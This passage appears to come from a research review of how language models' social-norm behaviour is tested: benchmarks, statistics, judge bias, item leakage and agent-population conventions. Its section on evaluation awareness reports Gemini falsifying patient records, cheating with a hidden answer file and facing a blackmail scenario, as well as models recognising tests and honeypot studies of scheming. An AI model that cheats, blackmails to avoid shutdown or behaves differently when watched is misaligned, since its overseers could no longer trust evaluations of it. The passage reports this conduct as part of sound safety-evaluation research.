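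The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while people gave their own. Someone who knows that most Americans disapprove of singing on a bus, but doesn't mind it herself, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a preference. That seems right for fighting in church but less so for kissing at the movies. The models evidently predict the American consensus very well. Testing whether they predict it better than people do would require a study in which people also predict the average.

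The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model is a poor way to check the first. Their ranking depends on the measure. Of the three newer models, GPT-5 made the predictions that explained the most variation (91 percent), but Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed more people on average error. A model that rated everything exactly one point too high would still explain all the variation, but its average error would be one point.

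### Learning an unfamiliar norm

A model can do well on everyday norms by drawing on its training text. NormGym, which appeared in November 2026, instead uses arbitrary norms that are unlikely to be in any training text. It puts a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or post office, drawn as a grid, with several other agents. Everyone has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and is subject to a norm that nobody explains to the newcomer. There are 50 norms in four families: where agents may go (access), how or when they may move (procedure), how they queue (coordination), and who gets a contested seat or door (allocation). An agent might have to leave by one particular door or stand in a zigzag queue. Agents can break the norm, but a red X visible to the others then marks the offender for one step.

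The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees the room, everyone's moves and any red X, then chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then keep its final statement unchanged and send the newcomer on new errands. For each norm, three are in the same room and three are in an unfamiliar one. An attempt is a joint success only if the newcomer completes both of its errands without any violations. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer that ignores norms and takes that route will fail.

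The table gives joint success in the familiar room, in percent.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

Four smaller open models scored at most 3.3 percent. The errands themselves were easy for the large models, and Opus 5 completed 95.7 percent of them. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its joint success from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The human figure of 88 percent is based on the best performance on each of 25 norms, from 50 people who tried two norms each, so it shows that the test is solvable but not how well an average person would do.

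To see how the newcomers learned, Li and colleagues had a model judge compare their written beliefs with the true norm over the 200 steps. Beliefs improved most after a newcomer's own violations, less after it saw others punished, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's written belief was that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without punishment. Sanctions in NormGym are immediate and public, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the belief. The model revised it only when its own move earned a red X. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

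The set-up may explain some of this. The newcomer's context held the last ten steps and a permanent list of the violations it had seen, so evidence of compliance soon disappeared while evidence of violations stayed. But this can't explain the run with the 173 moves. Those moves came at about three per step, so the context would have held around 30 counterexamples at any time. The set-up also doesn't obviously explain why newcomers learned less from other agents' violations than from their own.

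An agent that learns mainly from its own mistakes has to offend people in every new place before it can fit in. In a care home, it might walk in on a resident before learning which doors to leave closed. More time may not help much. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off before they were fully accurate, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and being punished.

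Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best of four training recipes rewarded the model both for choosing permitted moves and for judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Joint success rose from 0 to 13.7 percent (seven of 51 attempts). Errand completion also rose, from 23.5 to 44.1 percent, so part of the gain in joint success may come from better navigation. The model's beliefs still hardly changed when it watched others. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but nobody has reported trying it.

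A test of norm knowledge would not detect this weakness. It can only cover norms that its makers already know, which are mostly the ones people write about, and nobody in the scenario reacts to the answer. A model could predict American opinion on all 555 scenarios and still fail to identify whose armchair is whose in a particular common room. The evidence for this gap comes from different models, though, since Strimling and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. A shared battery would run both tests on the same models.

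### Telling norms from habits

Real communities more often respond to norm violations with silence than by explicitly marking them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) builds this into a test. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, discusses difficult exam questions with two other agents, which share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow their norm. Otherwise, they answer "No response." The 48 norms include writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A program can check most norms of this kind, so they do not need a judge.

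Newcomers with a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even with the much stronger Claude Sonnet, and they answered fewer than 30 percent of the exam questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate step, which they call a normative module. In it, a model studies the group's messages and edits the newcomer's message to fit. This helped a great deal, though how much depended on the model and the type of norm.

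The modules also copied the other agents' personal habits, which nobody enforced, and the modules that followed the norm best copied the most. One module wrote a rule requiring two symbols and the words "side" and "velmish", although the group enforced only one of the symbols. Children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying takes more effort. To test whether this was true of the modules, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The modules didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. The limit itself may have caused some of that fall, since several of the norms concern length.

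NormGym reports a milder result. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and added an irrelevant habit to every background agent. The model still solved six of them perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm. This may be partly because they chose norms the model had already solved, but the kind of punishment probably matters too. NormGym's red X identifies a single move, whereas the silence used in the other study could be a response to any part of a message. The two studies share two authors, so it would be useful for another group to repeat them.

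### Norms in conversation

People usually describe their problems to a chatbot and ask what to do. They rarely ask it to rate behaviour, such as belching on a bus, from 0 to 9. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, discusses problems sent in by listeners. In one, a listener's partner keeps seeing an ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. The models received only the dilemma, with no restrictions on how they answered.

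A model then breaks each answer into separate pieces of advice and notes whether the answer is for or against each one. A second model compares these with the panel's advice. Two pieces match if they involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. Let A be the number of matches on which model and panel take the same side, C the number on which they take opposite sides, and M and P the number of pieces that the model and the panel gave. There are two scores:

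stated agreement = A / (M + P)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

Suppose the panel offers eight pieces of advice, which is about average, and the model offers six. Three of the model's pieces match the panel's and take the same side, and one matches but takes the opposite side. Stated agreement is 3/14, or 0.21, and explicit agreement is 3/4. The overall score is their average, 0.48. If the model adds six sensible suggestions that the panel didn't think of, its overall score drops to 0.45. Two identical lists would get only 0.5 for stated agreement if each piece has a single match, so the highest overall score would be 0.75, not 1.

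Mistral Small 3.2, one of the smaller models, had the best overall score, 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were statistically tied at about 0.52. Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last with 0.484. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that Mistral Small gave shorter and more general advice than its larger counterpart, and the formula for stated agreement favours short answers. The ranking may therefore reflect brevity as much as any understanding of Danish norms. Asking Danes which advice they prefer would test this, but Kostiuk and colleagues have not yet compared their final scores with people's judgments. Gemma 3 27B was also used to match the advice, including its own, though people checked a sample of its matches.

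The panel is also a limited standard, because its members are often celebrities or politicians speaking on air, who may keep unpopular opinions to themselves. The test therefore measures agreement with what prominent Danes are willing to say in public, which is close to a norm but not quite the same as what most Danes think.

### Cooperation in games

In a game, unlike when giving advice, an agent may have to give something up to help another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

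*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play this and three similar games, with more than 50,000 decisions in total. Every model had instructions to maximize its own points. The newer models, with or without step-by-step reasoning, nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation pay:

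- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, so a match lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, steady cooperation earns about 10 points and steady defection about 7.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round but can see a partner's recent record. In a fuller version they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
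- **Mediation.** Players may let a third party choose for them. A mediator can promise to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does.
- **Contract.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay the other player 2 points, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column shows the results when models that earn more make up a growing share of the population.

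| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between rational players, so the gaps show how well the models could use each one. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easy to use because they state the new incentives outright, while a player has to interpret a reputation. The models interpreted reputations badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde warns that the study tried only one or two designs of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might close the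 gap. He proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on model cards, to record which design a study used, what it guarantees and how it failed.

CoopEval's connection to norms is less clear. The models were instructed to maximize their own points, so their low score without a mechanism partly reflects obedience to that instruction. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited their own payoff and strategy, and almost never a social norm. The test therefore measures whether a model can tell when cooperation is in its interest. A researcher would have to remove the instruction and see what changes to find out whether the model follows a norm of cooperating.

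### Realism, judges and comparison

Supporters of a public science of model behaviour want open tests of conduct to match those of capability, and they say such tests need three components. One is a realistic environment in which researchers can replay the same situation for every model. Researchers can copy actual use closely, for instance by running a model inside the software it would use at work, or vary the conditions widely to find out which ones produce the behaviour. The Danish dilemmas come close to the first approach and NormGym to the second. Researchers have less control in more realistic environments. NormGym, for example, can isolate the effect of a red X because its café is so unlike a real one.

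The proposal also includes reliable judges. This would involve writing the scoring rules after reading examples of real model behaviour, since edge cases are hard to foresee, and using software to flag new kinds of behaviour for people to review. A fixed rule can be unfair to a reply that the rule's writers didn't expect. In the Danish test, a model that asked the listener a question before advising would get no points for stated agreement, although a good friend might also ask first.

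The remaining component is meaningful comparison across systems and over time, which requires researchers to use the same method for every developer's models and change one thing at a time. This is difficult with games, because a model's score in CoopEval depends on which other models are playing. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second when all six models were equally common, but second to last after selection had changed the mix. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model could also change the other models' scores. If a battery includes games, researchers need to use a fixed set of opponents or rerun all the matches each time they add a model.

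Supporters also want the raw data to be public so that outsiders can look for behaviour that the original team didn't measure, challenge a bad test, or apply one team's scoring rules to another team's transcripts. A drawback of publishing the questions is that they may end up in the training data of later models.

### The software

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is free software for running such tests. An Inspect test has a dataset of prompts and right answers, a solver that sends each prompt to the model, and a scorer that grades the reply. For the norm-prediction study, the dataset would be the 555 scenarios with their average ratings, the solver would ask each question five times, and the scorer would calculate the error. To test a different model, the user changes its name in the command. Inspect saves a log of every run, including the individual samples, so users don't have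 to save the raw outputs themselves.

A companion library, Inspect Evals, collects finished tests. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, described running it in 2025, when it held just over 70 tests. It has since grown past 120, and its maintainers could not keep them all in one package. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, tests needed conflicting versions of other software, and thorough checks on every submission overburdened contributors. Since 8 May 2026, authors have kept new tests in their own repositories and sent the library only a short file that points there. They must use fixed versions of any outside files, but most quality checks are only for users' information and don't block a listing, so researchers should check a listed test before relying on it.

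The library is still active. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, and version 0.30.0 came out on 23 November 2026 (Generality Labs, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026). Only approved contributors can change the code, but anyone can report a faulty test and upload the logs that show the fault. Much of the catalogue (UK AI Security Institute, *Evals*) tests coding, science and safeguards, and only a small part covers social behaviour. One of the social entries has 1,039 questions about Ugandan culture, including its social norms, and another has 201 on moral uncertainty. CoopEval and the Danish dilemmas have their own public repositories, and Wynn and colleagues have promised to release their code on publication.

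Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for behaviour that appears only over a longer conversation, such as flattery. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 opening scenarios, and its *Petri Bloom* generates new ones for a single behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. An optional add-on makes the test more lifelike by running it with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has given the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls it. Because the auditor adapts to what the target writes, two targets won't have quite the same conversation. Anyone publishing a score should name the auditor and the judge as well as the target.

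### A profile instead of an average

Even within a single test, the total score can be misleading. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 points in NormGym, but nearly all of that lead comes from the queueing norms, where it scored 66.7 percent against 20.8. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on norms about seats and other contested resources, with 48.5 percent against 30.3. That difference could be chance, since it reflects 16 successes against 10 in 33 attempts each. Still, Opus 5's higher total is no reason to choose it for assigning seats.

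The problem is worse across tests. In the table, Tern 4 is the invented model from the Leeds and Turin example, and Heron 2 is an invented rival.

| Test | Tern 4 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday norms: percentage of people it beats | 97 | 71 |
| Unfamiliar norms: joint success, percent | 18 | 52 |
| Dilemmas: agreement with panel, times 100 | 54 | 51 |
| Games with contracts: payoff, times 100 | 79 | 74 |
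| Average | 62 | 62 |

The averages are equal, but the models would suit different jobs. Tern 4 would be better for drafting a polite letter to an American customer. Heron 2 would be safer in a care home, where the staff have unwritten ways of doing things.

The tie also depends on the choice of units. Averaging treats beating one more percent of people as equal to completing one more errand in a hundred, and nothing justifies that equivalence. If the first row instead gave the percentage of variation explained, with figures of 88 for Tern 4 and 80 for Heron 2, the averages would become 60 and 64, and Heron 2 would win although neither model had changed. A care home could avoid the problem by setting a minimum for each score that matters to it. If it required 40 percent on unfamiliar norms, Tern 4 would fail however well it predicted American opinion.

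## Whether battery scores measure stable behaviour

The care home's minimum score is useful only if the test behind it is reliable and has construct validity. Reliability is how consistent a score stays when someone repeats the test or changes a detail that shouldn't matter. Construct validity is how well a test measures the trait it is said to measure.

A model can gain reliability without gaining validity. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments using rewards it assigned itself. Reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3 percent of cases before the training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But its rate of moral sycophancy, which means siding with whichever party tells the story, fell only from 45.3 to 44.0 percent.

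Validity does need reliability, however. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that measurement error weakens correlations, so an unreliable test cannot correlate strongly with anything. In the standard formula, a test's highest possible correlation with perfectly measured behaviour is the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.4 can reach at most 0.63, even if it measures exactly the right trait.

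### How far scores move

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) decided who was at fault. Another model then rewrote each dilemma without changing the underlying conflict, which two reviewers confirmed on a sample of 100. For a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva left the dilemma alone and changed the instructions.

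| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three identical runs that did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Trivial detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| Persuasive sentence added | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

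Trivial edits changed the models' answers no more than repeating the question did. Retelling the story changed them about three times as much. The effects could also be hard to predict. In one case, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. When he instead asserted that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

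van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the question matters more than anything else they varied. That is probably too strong. The sample for the last three rows has equal numbers of all four main verdicts, while in the full set more than half the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has more borderline cases. In the last row, a model also had to translate free advice into a verdict, and two people who tried this agreed only 66 percent of the time. The direction of that last change is clear, though. Models put the blame on the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases when told to judge, and in 9.2 percent when they simply received the dilemma. A battery that demands verdicts will make a model look sterner than it is with users.

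Some models' answers depend heavily on the order of the answer options. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the scale so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a similar reversal moved GPT-4o mini and Llama into a milder category on a depression scale. Playing a man rather than a woman significantly affected the results only for GPT-4o mini. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) offers its questionnaires in eight languages so that researchers can check whether scores stay the same across translations.

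Some instability appears only as a conversation continues, so repeating a test in new conversations does not reveal it. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports that models playing patients gave very similar scores across 50 separate runs, but that scores rose for four out of five models over nine neutral exchanges.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that order and wording shift human moral judgments too, and that it is still unsettled whether they shift models' judgments more. When Jung and colleagues rephrased their questions, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans. Models' inconsistency when a scale is reversed is harder to excuse, because reversing the scale has little effect on people.

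### What averaging can fix

A battery can ask each question in several ways and average the answers. The Spearman-Brown formula, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies to panels of model judges, predicts how much this helps. If one wording has reliability ρ, the average of K wordings has reliability

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

If one wording has a reliability of 0.4, ten wordings together have a reliability of 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87. The highest possible correlation with behaviour rises from 0.63 to 0.93. Five wordings give a reliability of 0.77, so the second five add much less than the first.

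This works because each wording raises some models' scores and lowers others', and these errors mostly cancel. The formula assumes that the wordings are equally good and their errors are independent. Ten light edits of one sentence will share many errors, so they will help less.

Averaging over wordings does not reduce errors that every wording shares. Suppose the scores of different models on one wording have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from the trait, 0.3 from skill at spotting the approved answer, and 0.6 from the wording. The trait and the skill affect scores on every wording, so reliability is 0.4. Averaging ten wordings cuts the variance from wording to 0.06 and raises reliability to 0.40/0.46, or 0.87. But the trait still accounts for only 0.10 of the remaining 0.46. The score's correlation with the trait rises from 0.32 to 0.47, and it cannot exceed 0.5 however many wordings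 are averaged.

An average can also hide instability that users would notice. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore suggests two further figures: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, and the share it gets right in at least one.

### Questionnaires written for people

Many studies of models' values borrow questionnaires that psychologists validated on people. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on three of these questionnaires with how the models behaved when writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on dilemmas. Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people; for example, the correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47. But the scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlation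 was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, yet its letters for women were full of words about warmth and kindness.

The letters may be at fault, since counting words is a crude way to measure sexism. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides a better check. It used prewritten replies to 104 real queries, and 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. These people's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the replies do reflect values. Song and colleagues then measured the probability that eight open models assigned to each reply. Two questionnaires on the same values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between questionnaires and replies was only about 0.3 for values, and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality.

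The proposed explanation is that a model can tell which trait a questionnaire item measures and give the socially approved answer. Disguising the items made the answers less consistent. Telling a model to play a member of some demographic group also shifted its questionnaire answers, much as real people in that group differ, but the probabilities it assigned to replies didn't shift to match. The replies were prewritten, however, and none of the eight models was a leading commercial one.

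The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that larger models trained to follow instructions give more reliable questionnaire scores. This addresses the complaint that scores are noisy, but not Song and colleagues' complaint about validity. Jung and colleagues offer a more promising remedy, keeping the psychological theory but testing behaviour close to real use. The test of American norms looks like a questionnaire but mostly avoids the validity problem, because it is meant to measure whether a model knows which answer people approve of.

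### Test items in the training data

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested whether 21 models had already learned four popular questionnaires. When the most informative word in each item was masked, GPT-5 supplied it 79 percent of the time, compared with an average of 39 percent across the models. The models also matched items to traits almost perfectly. When asked to produce a particular score on each item, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

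Only part of this is evidence of memorization. Anyone who understands English can tell that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" concerns extraversion, and can choose an answer that makes them look outgoing. When asked to recall an item from its number, the average model came no closer to the real text than a general definition of the trait would. GPT-5 came much closer, so the evidence for memorization is strong for some models and weak for others. Han and colleagues also showed that models can aim for a score when asked, but this doesn't establish whether they do so unasked.

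Rewording test items partly protects against memorization, because a model that has memorized an item may not give the memorized answer to a paraphrase. Rewording doesn't help if the model has learned the answer key or the scoring rule. In that case, researchers need to write new items and compare scores on the old and new ones.

### Judges with biases of their own

Open-ended tests avoid many of the problems of questionnaires, but they need a judge. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had seven language models choose the better of two answers, then added cues that should not matter. To allow for chance, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when a judge saw the same pair again. After this subtraction, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, the two older judges, but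 at most 6% for each of the five models from 2026.

Other biases have lasted longer. All five of the 2026 judges rated a better answer less favourably when it was padded with extra words, and emotional tone still affected their judgements. The tone result complicates social tests because tone may be part of the behaviour being tested, as when an apology should sound sorry. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so the judges may not have been reacting to tone alone.

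Consistency is no proof of fairness here either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, yet favoured one position about 62 and 69 percent of the time when an unbiased judge would have split evenly. Norman and colleagues also warn against reporting raw agreement with people, because a judge that guesses will agree with them fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

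κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On one set of answer pairs, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the correct labels 66 percent of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. It ranked 20th of the 21 judges on that set and 5th on another, so a judge needs to be checked on the battery it will score.

Judge models also favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Both groups ranked identical texts, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking such preferences to how predictable a text is to the judge.

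Battery makers can ask for each verdict with the options in both orders and choose judges unrelated to the models under test. Adding judges helps less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, because judges share errors. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return only a probability for each option. These changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts as the ordinary 2026 judges, and the two groups' sensitivity to individual prompts correlated at 0.95. People still have to check a sample of verdicts, especially where tone or length could affect the judge.

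### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and showed that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts that resemble ordinary use, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts. Models do not always mention that they recognize a test, so counting how often they mention it gives a poor estimate of awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5, but it brought up testing unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

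Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, and there is some evidence for this. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), suppressing internal activity linked to test awareness made an Anthropic model misbehave more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work on open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about testing barely changed the answers.

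In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that recognising a test scenario as artificial does not reliably improve a model's behaviour. The team ran Gemini in three public tests. In one, it could falsify a clinic's patient records to pass an audit. In another, it had to guess a number from unreliable hints and was told not to cheat, but it could open a file containing the answer. In the third, it could blackmail an executive who was about to erase it. The team then used a model judge to flag runs in which Gemini's reasoning clearly showed that it considered the scenario artificial. In the flagged runs, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

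When Gemini took a scenario to be artificial, it misbehaved less if it treated the scenario as a possible trap or safety test, and more if it treated it as a puzzle or a piece of fiction. In one case it called the task a "classic AI ethics test", manipulated the data anyway, and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle". An unrealistic test may therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so its score cannot serve as a worst case. Google DeepMind stresses that these are associations. Gemini might misbehave because it treats the scenario as a puzzle, or something else about the scenario might cause both.

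The best response is to make tests realistic. Krakovna, Lindner, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, set Gemini coding tasks in Google's real research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of its own. They found low rates of evaluation awareness and no unprompted scheming. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds a comparison with tasks from actual use. If evaluation awareness is just as common when the model does those tasks for real users, it does not make the test less representative. However, Google DeepMind found it very hard to provoke worrying behaviour without some drama in the scenario, and everyday scenarios may need many more runs to reveal anything.

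Awareness of being tested should matter less for tests of what a model can do than for tests of what it tends to do. A newcomer in NormGym's simulated café can't work out the queueing rule just by realizing that the café is fake. But a model might share more or less when real money is involved than it does in a game played for points.

### Public and private items

Anyone can check a published item, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, cites a case in which several model families did up to 13 percent worse on a private remake of a public arithmetic test. Hidden items resist this, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that they move authority to whoever holds them, because outsiders can't tell whether a score reflects skill or a favourable selection. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a researcher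 also has to send the items there and, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out, trust the company not to keep them.

Some tests combine hidden and published items to get some of the benefits of each. *NitiBench+* ranks models on 500 unpublished items, releases 498 similar ones for practice, and keeps 672 in reserve in case the ranking set leaks. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, hides its live items but publishes its methods, its results and sample items that it has never scored.

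Researchers can also look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on public and hidden items, since a model that trained on the public items should do unusually well on them. In *GIM* (2026), public and private scores correlated at about 0.97 over 47 model configurations, with no obvious outliers. In *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 hidden ones. These results are reassuring about models in general but are weak evidence about any one of them. For a model that gets about 70 percent right, the difference between its scores on 30 items and on 112 has a standard error of about 9 points, so training on the public items would have to add about 18 points to be detectable. With 500 items of each kind, about 6 points would be enough.

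Private items also have to change, because leaks accumulate. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new items don't stay new for long once published. A battery's makers could keep each set private for a fixed period, then release it with the answers and the judge's verdicts. If they publish a hash of the hidden file at the start, anyone can later confirm that they didn't alter the items after seeing the scores. They would also need to carry some hidden items over from one set to the next, or a change in difficulty could look like a change in the models.

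None of this stops a developer from testing many versions of a model and announcing only the best, a problem that *LLM Olympiad* (2026) finds in closed tests as well. The battery's operator could require developers to register each attempt and publish every result.

Rotating items would take much more work for some social tests than for others. NormGym's makers can simply invent another queueing rule, whereas new questions about everyday American norms require another survey. Keeping items secret is also a bigger problem for social tests than for arithmetic tests, because people may reasonably dispute the answer key. A Danish listener can disagree with a radio panel's advice only after seeing it, so the makers of such a test should release old items soon enough for objections to change the next set.

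## Protocols for experiments on populations of agents

Evaluation batteries, even reliable and valid ones, test agents alone or in small numbers. Companies increasingly use agents in groups, and a group can settle on a convention (a choice that members make because they expect the others to make it) that the usual test of one member would not predict. The naming game, a standard experiment on conventions, shows how this happens.

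### How a convention spreads

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, played the game with groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. Each turn has four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.
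4. Each agent's memory gains a record of the two choices and the result. It holds only the last five interactions, so the oldest record drops out.

The prompt does not mention a group, and agents are rewarded only for matching their current partner. At first most pairs fail, since random choices among ten letters match only one time in ten. But an agent that succeeds tends to try the same letter with its next partner, and an agent that fails tends to switch. Each success puts a letter into more agents' memories, which makes that letter more likely to succeed again, and eventually one letter replaces the rest. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter within 15 rounds, where each agent gets a turn or two per round on average, while groups running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

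### A bias that no agent starts with

Some letters won more often than others, even though all were equally good. Ashery and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 tries, which is consistent with no preference. After one interaction, the choices were still balanced.

By the third interaction, the agents favored M. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85 percent of the time. An unbiased agent would choose Q just as often after playing Q against M and then M against Q, but these agents chose it only 45 percent of the time. Overall, 56 percent of third choices were M. That small lead grew because M then appeared in more successful pairs, and M usually won.

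A bias test that gives the model no history would miss this. In principle, researchers can still predict the group's behaviour from the rules for who meets whom and how an agent responds to every possible history, which they can measure one agent at a time.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority can overturn a convention. They took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always play the other. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority succeeds once it reaches about 25 percent of the group. Among the models, the threshold ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 to 67 percent for Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Part of that range may come from the set-up, because the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents, so 2 percent is a single agent, and each agent remembered three interactions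 instead of five.

### Group size

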